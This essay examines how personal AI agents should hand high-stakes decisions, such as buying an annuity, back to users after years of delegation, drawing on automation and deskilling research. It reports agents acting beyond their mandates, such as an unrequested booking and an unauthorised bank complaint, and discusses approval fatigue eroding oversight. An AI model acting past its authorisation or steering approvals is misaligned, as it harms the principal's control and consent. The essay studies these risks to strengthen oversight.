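# Handing high-stakes decisions back to people after long delegation to AI agents

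## Why a delegated decision may have to come back

A personal AI agent is a system that carries out tasks through its user's own accounts and only occasionally asks for instructions. Users who hand over work also give it less of the attention that kept them informed. Some decisions may still be theirs to make, and after long delegation they may be badly prepared for them.

Suppose a woman of 55 gives an AI agent control of her pension, savings and household bills. The agent moves money between funds, files her taxes and changes her insurers, and it does all this well. For twelve years she approves whatever it proposes. At 67, nine years after she last read a fund statement, she has to decide whether to exchange most of her savings for a lifetime annuity, under which an insurer pays her an income until she dies. She cannot undo the purchase after a short cancellation period. If she keeps the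 money invested, she can still spend it freely and leave the rest to her children, but she may outlive it. The agent recommends the annuity and asks for her approval.

The woman is the principal, the person whose decision it is, and the agent is the AI system that acts for her. Her mandate is what she has authorised the agent to do, within what limits and for how long. The handover is the process of returning one decision from the agent to her. It begins with the first warning and ends when her choice is recorded. Meaningful consent is authorisation by someone who is able to decide, understands what matters in the choice, and is free to refuse.

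In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) list properties of a task that bear on how to delegate it. Two of these help explain why the annuity decision might return to the woman when so many others did not. The first is reversibility. The researchers want stricter controls on a financial trade or a sent email than on a draft, and she cannot reverse an annuity. The second is subjectivity, the degree to which success is a matter of preference. They expect that a human will have to specify the values for highly subjective tasks, and no market data can settle whether a secure income matters more to her than a legacy. It is still open to dispute whether a very capable agent should hand back even such a decision. The list also covers duration, but the longest process it describes is one "spanning days or weeks".

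### Personal agents in late 2026

Meta released its agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Muse can browse, fill in forms, book travel and negotiate for its user, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises that the agent checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and that users can see a complete audit trail of what it has done and plans to do. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that by 21 October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of more than $200. Regular use looks smaller, since just over 4 million people used Muse in any way at least once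 a week, according to internal Meta data from some weeks after the launch, reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots. Its Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), described them as always-on agents with their own cloud computer and connections to more than 4,000 apps. At first, personal users needed a $100-a-month subscription. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to its $20 plan and to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* now advertises them for "ongoing responsibilities". In one example, a dot notices a price cut on a television the user bought weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. In another, a dot monitors the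 user's internet bill.

These mandates are small. American users approve a dot's purchases through a ChatGPT wallet, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. When a shop does not accept the payments company Stripe's checkout service, Stripe issues Muse a single-use card limited to the approved purchase. OpenAI tracks its agents' everyday performance with an evaluation that covers tasks such as booking classes, ordering groceries and leaving mailing lists. Managing money is an obvious next step, though. When OpenAI let users link their bank accounts to ChatGPT in spring 2026, the chatbot could read transactions but not change anything; the company said more than 200 million people a month ask the chatbot about budgeting, investment and planning, Gizmodo reported.

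Some agents have already done more than their users or the banks intended. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, collects several cases from the summer and autumn. One investor asked an assistant called Instinct to find open restaurant tables, but it booked one, and cancelling cost him $200. In October, large financial institutions reported personal agents operating in online accounts, including one that telephoned a bank to file a complaint nobody had authorised. JPMorgan Chase blocked agents it had not vetted, while a White House adviser replied that customers had shared their data willingly. Vogel, who runs a group concerned with AI governance, concludes that nobody has yet settled what authorisation means when software acts. Hers is an opinion piece built on press reports, so it shows that these things happen but not how often.

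At the start of December 2026, Muse was twelve weeks old and Dots was nine. No one has observed a handover after years of delegation to such an agent, and even Muse's first users could not reach twelve years before September 2038. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly reported incidents by what broke down between the agent and the people around it. They found that what a person could know, stop or undo depended heavily on how much the agent did between human contacts. They used only two broad levels of autonomy, because incident reports seldom record approval rules or an agent's persistence consistently enough for finer distinctions. The incidents also cannot be sorted by length of delegation, so they do not show what happens when people take decisions back after years.

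### Four things the principal may lack

The woman with the annuity may lack current facts, such as how much she has, what she owes, what insurers now offer someone of her age and health, and how each option would be taxed. This is the easiest gap to fill, since the agent can put most of these facts on a page. But she will then be relying on the agent for the facts she needs to judge its recommendation.

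Skill is harder to supply. Suppose two insurers quote for the same sum. One offers $6,000 a year for life, and the other offers $4,000 rising by 3% each year. Even with every figure she needs, she may not see that the rising income takes until the fifteenth year to overtake the level one, when she is 81, and that the total she has received catches up only in the twenty-seventh. She may also not think to ask what inflation would do to the level income. People who regularly deal with such questions make these comparisons out of habit, and there is evidence that such habits weaken with disuse.

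She may also not know what the agent has already chosen. If it moved a third of her savings seven years ago into a fund with a heavy exit charge, or let an old guarantee lapse, her present options partly result from its choices, and a list of those options will not show this. An audit trail is of limited help because ten actions a day for twelve years produce some 44,000 entries. Problems can also take time to surface. Vogel cites a security firm's public list of 59 agent incidents, in which the median case took 70 days to come to light.

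People may want that history because the agent may have served someone else's interests. Economists call it a principal-agent problem when someone acting for another person has different interests and can hide this. Tomašev and colleagues think most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda of their own, though a badly specified objective can lead to similar results. But the companies behind the agents do have interests. Osmonbekov reported that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. If an agent had bought someone's insurance on such terms for a decade, that person would have good reason to ask which insurers had paid a fee.

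Last, she may have no settled view of what she now wants. At 55 she cared about leaving money to her children. Since then one of them has grown rich, she has fallen ill, and nobody has asked her to reconsider. Meanwhile, the agent will have formed its own picture of her. Meta presents Muse's ability to act on details a person mentioned only once as a convenience. That is harmless enough for a dinner invitation, but a passing remark about disliking risk, made in 2027, is a poor basis for an irrevocable contract in 2039. If the decision is to be hers, she needs to have thought about it herself, even if the agent can accurately predict what she would prefer.

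A person may have one of these deficits without the others. A retired actuary who delegated out of boredom may have all the skill needed but not know what the agent did in 2031. Someone who reads every monthly summary may know her exact balance but never have considered what she wants the money for. The deficits also take different amounts of time to fix. A briefing can bring someone up to date on the facts in an afternoon, but a history that nobody kept in usable form is hard to reconstruct even with plenty of time, and changing one's mind about one's children may take months.

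### What a "yes" from such a person authorises

The woman might also have approved keeping the money invested if the agent had recommended that with an equally fluent explanation. If so, the agent effectively made the decision, and her approval neither protects against its mistakes nor shows what she wants.

Misunderstanding also limits what an approval covers, because people agree to things as they understand them. If someone approves an annuity believing that whatever remains will pass to her children, but the contract pays nothing after her death, her approval does not cover that contract. A longer confirmation screen would not correct her false belief.

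People often consent on trust. Patients do not study anaesthetics before an operation, and clients sign deeds they could not have drafted. The woman might reasonably say that the agent should choose because it has looked after her well for twelve years. That would be a real decision, and perhaps a wise one, but she would be widening the agent's mandate rather than choosing an annuity, and she has to know that. She also needs some reason to trust the agent on this sort of question. Choosing insurers well for twelve years is only modest evidence that it will get a single irreversible choice right, when she will not learn the results until her eighties. Meaningful consent has other conditions, but an approval she would have given to anything does not meet even these two.

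Approving a decision without understanding it still shifts responsibility. Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as involving a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. An empty approval returns accountability to the principal while the agent keeps the effective authority. Companies may find that useful, because Vogel notes that California law no longer lets them escape civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. A customer's recorded click could give them another argument, whatever she understood.

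### Three older fields with a similar problem

Nobody can yet study the case directly, so most of the useful evidence comes from pensions, medical decisions made for someone else, and the return of control to drivers and pilots. These settings differ from AI delegation, and from one another, in ways that determine how widely a finding applies.

| Field | How long someone or something else has been in charge | Time for the decision | Stakes | Competence of whoever or whatever was in charge |
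|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | Decades | Months or longer | Income for the rest of life | A default fund follows a fixed investment rule and gives no advice |
| Medical proxy decisions | Hours to years | Minutes to weeks | Survival, suffering, the manner of dying | A relative may know the patient well and seldom has medical training |
| Automated driving and flying | Minutes to hours at a stretch | Seconds to minutes | Lives, including those of bystanders | Good within set conditions, unreliable outside them |
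| Personal AI agents | Months so far | Seconds to months | From a small purchase to a home or medical care | Broad and improving, possibly above the principal's own |

Pension savers are the closest match in duration. Many join a scheme automatically through an employer, stay in its default fund, and face their first serious choice when they are about to retire. Since 2015, most people in Britain with a pot of invested pension savings have been able to take cash, draw an income from investments or buy an annuity. Researchers can therefore study how people decide after decades of inattention. But a default fund does much the same thing throughout, so savers have little history to catch up on. It also uses no information about the saver's family and offers no arguments for any option. Automated investment services, which have rebalanced private portfolios for more than a decade, are a slightly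 closer match, but they too mostly apply set rules to a single kind of task.

Medicine usually deals with the opposite handover, in which a patient can no longer decide and a proxy, often a spouse or adult child, takes over. In many of these cases the patient never takes the decision back. The field is therefore most useful for cases where a principal has become unable to choose, and for the general question of how well anyone can predict what another person would want. A proxy's strengths are nearly the reverse of an AI agent's. A husband of forty years may know his wife's values but struggle with the prognosis, while an AI agent may handle the prognosis easily but know her values only from her messages and purchases.

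The moment when a person takes back control has been studied most closely in automated vehicles and aircraft, where experimenters can time and film people. Researchers have worried for decades that reliable automation leaves people badly prepared for the rare occasions when they have to step in. Wang and colleagues point out that the older research on sparse supervision dealt with trained operators of fixed-function automation, whereas personal agents serve ordinary users who delegate open-ended tasks in everyday language. The reason for returning control also differs. A car hands control to its driver because it has reached, or is about to reach, the limit of what it can do, and a driver who takes over competently makes everyone safer. The woman's agent could easily buy the annuity, but it returns the decision because the decision is hers, even though she may well choose worse than the agent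 would have.

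## What the principal loses during delegation, and what slows the loss

How well the woman chooses at 67 depends partly on how twelve years of delegating her decisions have affected her. Nobody has measured this effect in people who use personal AI agents. But for more than forty years, researchers have studied people who supervise machines, and they can explain fairly well how such people lose the ability to take over.

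### Why the hardest work falls to the person with the least practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, where engineers automated what they could and left operators the tasks they couldn't, including stepping in when something went wrong. Running the plant by hand had taught operators how it behaved and kept them aware of what it was doing. Automation took that experience away, but operators still had to step in when conditions were abnormal and the job required more skill than usual.

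Operators lose two kinds of knowledge, at different speeds. Their long-term knowledge of how the plant works fades because people easily recall only what they use often. They also build this knowledge only by acting and seeing the results, so Bainbridge expected little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. They lose knowledge of the plant's current state much faster. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Human-factors researchers now use the term situation awareness for knowing the present state of a task, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The out-of-the-loop problem is the reduced ability to understand and take over a task that has been running automatically.

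Watching a machine is a poor substitute for running it. According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person can effectively monitor a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them fill in a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. An AI agent could similarly hide a growing shortfall in the woman's budget by moving money between her accounts.

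Her agent took over the small jobs from which people learn about money, such as comparing insurers, spotting a fee or deciding how much cash to keep. The annuity decision needs the same habits, with far more at stake. She probably has months to catch up on her finances, while a plant operator may have only minutes to work out what is happening. Losing current knowledge is therefore much less serious for her than for an operator or a pilot, but losing skill could be just as bad.

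### Pilots and colonoscopists

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in aircraft with a navigation computer. All had trained thoroughly in flying on basic instruments, but only two still practised it even occasionally, and none practised navigating by radio beacon.

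| Task without the usual automation | Attempts with a significant error |
|---|---|
| Holding a course on arrival | 1 of 48 |
| Holding an altitude on arrival | 5 of 48 |
| Tuning a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Finding the point at which to abandon a landing | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning a landing | 6 of 16 |

The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound, and they remembered how to work the beacon equipment. They made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next, and only one of the 16 completed the navigation exercise without any such error. In another test, the experimenters disabled the failure warnings and fed the pilots false airspeed readings. Every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but 15 of them carried on until the stall warning went off, and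 half the group set it off at least four times.

The more often pilots' thoughts strayed from the flight, the more navigation errors they made, and this difference in attention accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow along while the computer works. That may be right, but with 16 people, some may simply have been less attentive both before and during the test. No one had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the study does not measure decline directly.

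Casner and colleagues describe an experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying altogether and tested them four months later. The pilots' skill at scanning the instruments and handling the controls had held up well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of steps and doing mental calculations. Comparing two annuity quotes is entirely mental work, so the woman needs the kind of skill that deteriorated in the pilots.

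The best-known evidence of experts losing skill after exposure to AI comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI on some days to help doctors spot polyps. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

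AI may not have caused all of that. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations nearly doubled. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said this extra workload could be an explanation, in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025). Doctors also found adenomas in only 25.3% of the AI-assisted examinations in the later period, which is still below the old unaided rate. A busier clinic or a different mix of patients could explain that at least as well as lost skill could.

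*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in unaided detection over a longer period. The study followed a single centre with AI in half of its examination units from 2021 to 2023, and compared 4,712 matched patients. Doctors who had been good at unaided detection beforehand maintained their higher rate. Both studies were observational, and in both, doctors still did a large share of examinations without AI. They therefore provide little evidence about someone who stops doing the task completely, as the woman did.

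### Losing a skill and never learning it

The randomised trials of 2026 mostly concern people who are still learning or practising a skill. In the first experiment of Liu and colleagues' *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 191 people worked on a set of fraction problems with an AI assistant and then had to continue without it, while 163 others worked unaided throughout. The assistant gave a full solution to anyone who typed "answer?". *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) puts the harm to later unaided performance at about 0.42 standard deviations across trials with 1,222 participants. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had used AI would score at about the 34th percentile of those who had not. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

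Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it and did not finish the learning task significantly faster. The developers who handed the work to the AI scored lowest. But they chose to use it that way, so they may have been weaker or less interested to begin with.

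AI help does not always have this effect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports a 211-person trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026) in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who had the assistant explain ideas gained most, while those who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. This comparison, too, rests on how people chose to use the assistant.

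None of these trials shows an established skill decaying over years. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes the same point about Liu's and Shen's results, and also cites work by Karny and colleagues (2024) that found no drop in skill after people had used AI. The longest study it describes covers 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months. After starting to use AI, they had higher homework marks and lower closed-book exam marks. The study was not randomised, and the pupils were still learning the material.

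In the evidence so far, only the 1971 flying experiment and the two colonoscopy studies track skills that people already had. The woman once knew how to read a fund statement and compare insurers, and she may have lost those skills. She had never learned how to choose an annuity, because she had never bought one. She might have learned some of what she needed by continuing to manage her own savings, and the trials suggest she would have learned less by watching an agent do it.

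She may also misjudge how much she still knows. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people's scores with AI overstated what they could do without it. After the AI was removed, those who had asked it for help solved 3.42 items a minute, against 3.86 for those who had not. Since participants chose whether to ask, AI may not explain the gap. But twelve years of good returns, earned by the agent, could give the woman a similarly false impression of her own skill. Ageing may also have dulled her judgement, and would have done so even if she had delegated nothing.

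### Does supervising an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to judge an agent's actions while pursuing their own goal, and the actions arrive faster than anyone can properly review them. Many users start approving out of habit, a decline in attention known as approval fatigue. They then get less practice at judging, which leaves them less able to judge the next time.

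Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop, though they do not report a case where it has happened. If a company trains its agent on what users approve, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about supervising coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked for the same company as the researchers. Developers found the agents' code hard to review and took shortcuts, such as treating a passed test as proof that the code was correct. The interviews give a good idea of how busy professionals supervise agents, but the researchers didn't test whether the developers had become worse at it.

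Mitchell and colleagues give several replies to the objection that these effects are modest and temporary, since people may learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines and autocomplete. A search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. Users already report trouble keeping their attention on agents' work, and brain recordings have shown reduced connectivity in people writing with language models. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to have time to adapt.

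The comparison with search engines is fair, but it explains why supervision is difficult without showing that supervisors get worse. Brain recordings made during a task cannot settle whether they do. Contractor and Reyes's trial and the steady detection rates in Okumura's study both favour the sceptic. The evidence from pilots supports a narrower claim, that mental skills fade when people stop using them. That is enough to worry about in the woman's case, because she hardly supervises her agent, let alone enough to be worn out by it.

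To counter the loss, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, switch between assisted and unassisted versions of it, and retrain periodically. They wrote these measures mainly for organisations, which can schedule training. A private person would have to arrange it alone or ask the agent to do so, and might not want the training at all. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users tend to dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

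### Regular unaided practice

Every few months, the agent could take a real decision from the woman's accounts, remove its recommendation and ask her to work through the decision herself, without moving any money. She might compare two home insurance policies one quarter and look for the fees in a fund statement the next. She would see the agent's conclusion and reasoning only afterwards. Bainbridge wanted operators to run the plant by hand for a short time each shift or, if that wasn't possible, to practise on a simulator. For learning a plant's basic behaviour, Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator would be enough.

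The best experimental support for this comes from *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996). In a flight simulation lasting three half-hour sessions, participants had to notice when an automated engine monitor failed, and they did this poorly for the first 40 minutes. Some then monitored the engine themselves for ten minutes, and they caught significantly more failures after handing the task back. This was true both when the experimenters gave everyone in a group the ten minutes of manual monitoring and when they gave it only to people who had been performing poorly. An agent might therefore be able to leave its principal alone until the principal does poorly on an occasional check.

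Practice has to vary, though. Pilots in Casner's study who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better in the simulated failures than the other pilots. The researchers suspect this is because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. Similarly, a woman who compares home insurers every year may get good at that without getting much better at other decisions.

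The main drawback is the time it takes her. Two hours a quarter comes to 96 hours over twelve years, and she hired an agent to avoid this work. Fewer sessions might be enough, but it is hard to know how few. American rules let a private pilot go almost two years without flying before taking up an aircraft alone in clear conditions, but only six months before flying on instruments, which is more mentally demanding. Nobody has established such an interval for household finance. Parasuraman's experiment lasted only an hour and a half and measured alertness, so it offers no direct evidence that practice preserves judgement for years. It is also unknown whether practice on small financial questions would help with a rare and unfamiliar one.

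### Periodic review of the mandate

Unlike practice, a yearly review of the mandate could show the woman what her agent has done and update the agent's idea of what she wants. She would look at the few decisions from the past year that narrowed her later options, such as moving money into a fund with an exit charge. She would also reconsider what the agent may do without asking, and learn of any large decision she is likely to face within a few years.

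It matters whether the principal or the agent describes her aims first. If the agent opens with "you prefer low risk and want to leave money to your children", she can agree without thinking. If she has to state her aims before seeing the agent's version, any difference may reveal that she has changed her mind, or that the agent misunderstood her years ago. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar step for individual decisions, with users recording their own view before they see a recommendation.

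Michael Schrage of the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy has proposed two tools that could support such a review. An Agent Charter sets out which of a person's interests the agent may represent, what it may decide alone and what it must bring back to the person. Reflective Escrow holds a proposed decision and the reasoning behind it before the agent acts. Schrage points out that people have competing wishes. A finance chief may only want to clear the queue at midnight, but would have questioned half the items in it in the morning. A charter written calmly could protect the principal from instructions they give on a bad day. But it could also hold someone of 67 to what she wanted at 55, so it needs a revision date.

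Schrage's proposal is theoretical, and no study has tested whether yearly reviews keep people informed or their instructions up to date. A review would take only an hour a year, but it may achieve little, because people can review a system without paying attention, as the plant operators did when they copied down readings without noticing them. An expiry date on the mandate would force the woman to attend the review but not to think carefully about it, and if she were ill when the mandate expired, her bills might go unpaid. One compromise is to let routine payments continue while any wider powers lapse.

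### Small real decisions

The woman could also keep a few decisions permanently, such as choosing her home insurer each year or managing $3,000 of her savings. The agent should not make a shortlist or quietly correct a poor choice, because it is easy to rush a decision when a mistake won't cost any money.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had 30 people work on a simulated control task with varying amounts of automation. When the automation failed, people recovered worse if it had been carrying out the task for them. This suggests that the woman should gather the quotes, choose and sign up herself, instead of picking from a list the agent has prepared. However, the participants were handling a fast-moving simulation, and nobody has tested this with a decision made once a year.

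A mistake such as overpaying for insurance by $150 a year will have cost her $1,800 by the time the annuity decision arrives. She may not learn much from it either. Bainbridge held that people build working knowledge through feedback, and feedback about money is often slow or misleading, as when a foolish investment rises for years. The agent could help by discussing her reasoning as soon as she decides, before the outcome is known.

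### When it is better to relearn

When a decision is foreseeable, years of practice may be a poor use of time. Suppose a 20-hour course at 66 would bring the woman to the same standard as 96 hours of practice spread over twelve years. If there is a 70% chance that she will ever face the annuity decision, and she takes the course only if she does, she would spend an average of 14 hours on it. The figures are invented, and practice would help with other decisions too, but it would have to help a lot to justify the extra hours. People also tend to relearn things faster than they first learned them.

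Bainbridge came to the opposite conclusion about industrial plants. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators who rarely have to step in get so little experience on the job. Those operators had to be ready at any moment, and a plant can spread the cost of training over many shifts. A private person with a year's notice of a single decision doesn't have to stay ready and can't spread the cost.

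The principal may have to take over at short notice if a bank blocks the agent, as JPMorgan Chase has done with some, or if the company behind it closes. It therefore makes sense for the principal to keep up a few basic skills, such as finding every account, paying the essential bills and recognising a fraudulent request. Half a day of practice a year might be enough, although nobody has tested this.

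A course taken late cannot supply a missing record of the agent's choices or settle what the principal now wants. The yearly review seems the easiest of the three procedures to justify, even though it has the weakest experimental support, because it takes little effort and protects what she would find hardest to recover.

A course at 66 is a worse substitute when the person has never managed money. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills. Someone who gives an agent control of their first pay packet at 22 would have to learn from scratch at 66, with their life savings at stake.

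## Deciding which decisions to hand back

If twelve years of delegation have left the woman a poor judge of annuities, she might do better to let the agent choose. It can compare every insurer's rates, and if she chooses badly, she could be poorer for thirty years. Anyone who thinks she should decide has to answer this objection before planning how to warn and brief her.

### Should the more capable party decide?

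AI company leaders argued in public about a much larger version of this question in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will cede authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. People who hold this view argue that once statistics show automated cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive far less. By the same reasoning, they say, it would be irrational or even unethical to withhold control from an AI that could prevent disasters better than any person. Mills quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions.

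Rival executives objected. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, wrote that nobody should be content to see society pass into AI's control, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) describes Amodei's reply, posted the day the article appeared. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will, and wrote that society should not trade away its legitimacy or its right to govern itself for greater efficiency or safety. He argued that an autocracy might decide faster than a democracy, but that its speed would not justify it. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build.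 Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by it.

These executives all sell AI products and were arguing about whole societies, so their dispute settles little about one woman's savings. Amodei's distinction helps, but the annuity falls on both sides of it. An agent can complete the purchase from beginning to end, but choosing between a secure income and a legacy is closer to governing part of her life. Driving is also an unusually favourable example, because nearly all passengers want to arrive alive and accident statistics can show which driver is better at that, whereas there is no such agreed goal for the annuity.

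Being better at choosing does not entitle anyone to choose for another adult. A surgeon who is sure that an operation would help still needs the patient's agreement. This reply does not depend on who would choose better, so improvements in agents do not weaken it. But the woman's right to decide does not mean she would be wise to use it, and she could knowingly authorize the agent to pick an annuity for her.

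Accountability is a weaker reason to hand a decision back. If the annuity turns out badly, she will live on the smaller income while the agent loses nothing, so it seems fair that she should choose. However, a company could promise to compensate customers for its agent's bad choices. The company would then be accountable for the result even though she hadn't made the decision.

Whether an agent is better than a person at making a decision also depends on what the agent is trying to achieve. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people give up control in conversations with chatbots, counts major life decisions and choices among competing values as value-laden. It distinguishes AI advice that reflects values the user has already expressed from advice that introduces a value the user has not endorsed. An agent that recommends the annuity because "security matters most at your age" introduces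 its own value, even if its arithmetic is good. The agent could check for this before sending a recommendation.

For some choices, the woman may not yet have a preference for the agent to predict, however well it can predict her values. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) sorts decisions by how far people can delegate them, and it leaves humans in the lead where preferences are "constructed", meaning that people form them while choosing. The woman may discover how much she minds losing access to her savings only when she seriously considers giving it up.

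### What marks a decision for return

*Who Are We Recommending To?* would let an agent transact alone when the user's preferences are explicit, the outcome is easy to verify and the stakes are low. As any of these conditions weakens, the agent would instead prepare a shortlist, and for the most serious decisions it would only filter options or supply context. For someone returning after years away, four criteria seem more useful: the stakes, how hard the act is to undo, how far the right answer depends on the principal's values, and whether the mandate covers the act. *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark of when models ask permission, varies three of the four.

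| Decision the woman's agent might face | Stakes | Can she undo it? | Does it depend on her values? | Does the mandate cover it? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renew home insurance on similar terms | Low | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Act and report |
| Move savings between two similar funds with no exit charge | High | Yes | Little | Yes | Act and report |
| Pay a large, undisputed tax bill | High | With difficulty | No | Yes | Check the figures and pay |
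| Give $200 to a political campaign | Low | Rarely | Entirely | No | Ask her in one line |
| Let an old pension guarantee lapse | High | No | Partly | Unclear | Return the decision |
| Buy a lifetime annuity | High | No | Largely | No | Return the decision |

Stakes alone are a poor guide to which decisions to hand back. The tax bill may be the largest payment of the year, but only one amount is correct, so her opinion can't improve it. The donation is small, but only she can say whether to make it. She can decide that in a few seconds, while the guarantee and the annuity need a full handover with time to prepare. Stakes should also be measured relative to the person, since $500 is negligible for some households and a month's food for others.

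The mandate works differently from the other criteria, because an agent should not take even a trivial step that nobody has authorised. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes a "delegation envelope", the set of actions allowed by rules that a person or institution has approved. The agent acts freely inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and outside it either refers the matter to someone else or does nothing. In practice, an agent has to infer much of this from ordinary language, and "look after my pension" could mean many things. A second version of the envelope therefore lets the agent act only if it is likely enough to have authority, and may require more certainty for more severe actions. Being 90% sure might be enough to switch a person's insurer but not to buy them an annuity.

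### Small choices that use up a large one

Few agent actions look serious on their own. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude assess nearly a million individual actions by agents running on its systems, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Almost half of the actions were software engineering, so the figure may not hold for household affairs. More importantly, Anthropic could not see how actions combined over time.

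Suppose an agent manages the affairs of a man of 80 who lives alone. In March it turns down a sheltered flat nearby because he doesn't need one yet. In June it spends $14,000 of his savings on a stairlift and a new bathroom. In October it extends his contract with a home-care company for two years in return for a discount. Each step is sensible and within its mandate. The next spring his family asks whether he should stay at home or move, but the flat is gone, the money for a deposit has been spent on the home improvements, and he would have to pay a penalty to leave the care contract. Together, the agent's decisions have nearly settled where he will live, without it ever asking him where he wanted to live.

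To prevent this, the agent needs a short list of large decisions its principal is likely to face, with the options each one requires. It would check the list before every action and before letting anything lapse, since the man lost the flat through a refusal rather than a purchase. The handover should begin before the first step, however small, that removes an important option or makes it much more expensive. For the woman, that means before her savings go into the fund with the heavy exit charge, perhaps seven years before she buys anything.

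Spending limits are a cruder protection, and they have to apply to total spending, because an agent that may spend up to $1,000 at a time without asking can spend $52,000 a year in weekly payments. Even a limit on the total would not cover the refusal of the sheltered flat, because refusing it cost nothing.

The list has to be short because nearly every choice closes off some option, and an agent that asked each time would ask constantly. The list will also miss decisions that arise from events nobody foresaw, such as a divorce or a child's sudden need for money, so the agent should normally prefer the more flexible of two similar choices. Flexibility can cost money, though, since a fund without an exit charge may have higher fees.

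### Horvitz's rule for acting or asking

An agent also needs a way to decide whether a question is worth the principal's time. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) proposed a rule based on expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. He illustrated it with LookOut, a program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated how likely they were to want to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, it waited, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

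Call the probability that the user wants the action *g*. There are four possible outcomes, because the user may or may not want the action and the program may or may not take it. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and compares two sums:

expected utility of acting = *g* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *g*) × u(act, unwanted)

expected utility of not acting = *g* × u(don't act, wanted) + (1 − *g*) × u(don't act, unwanted)

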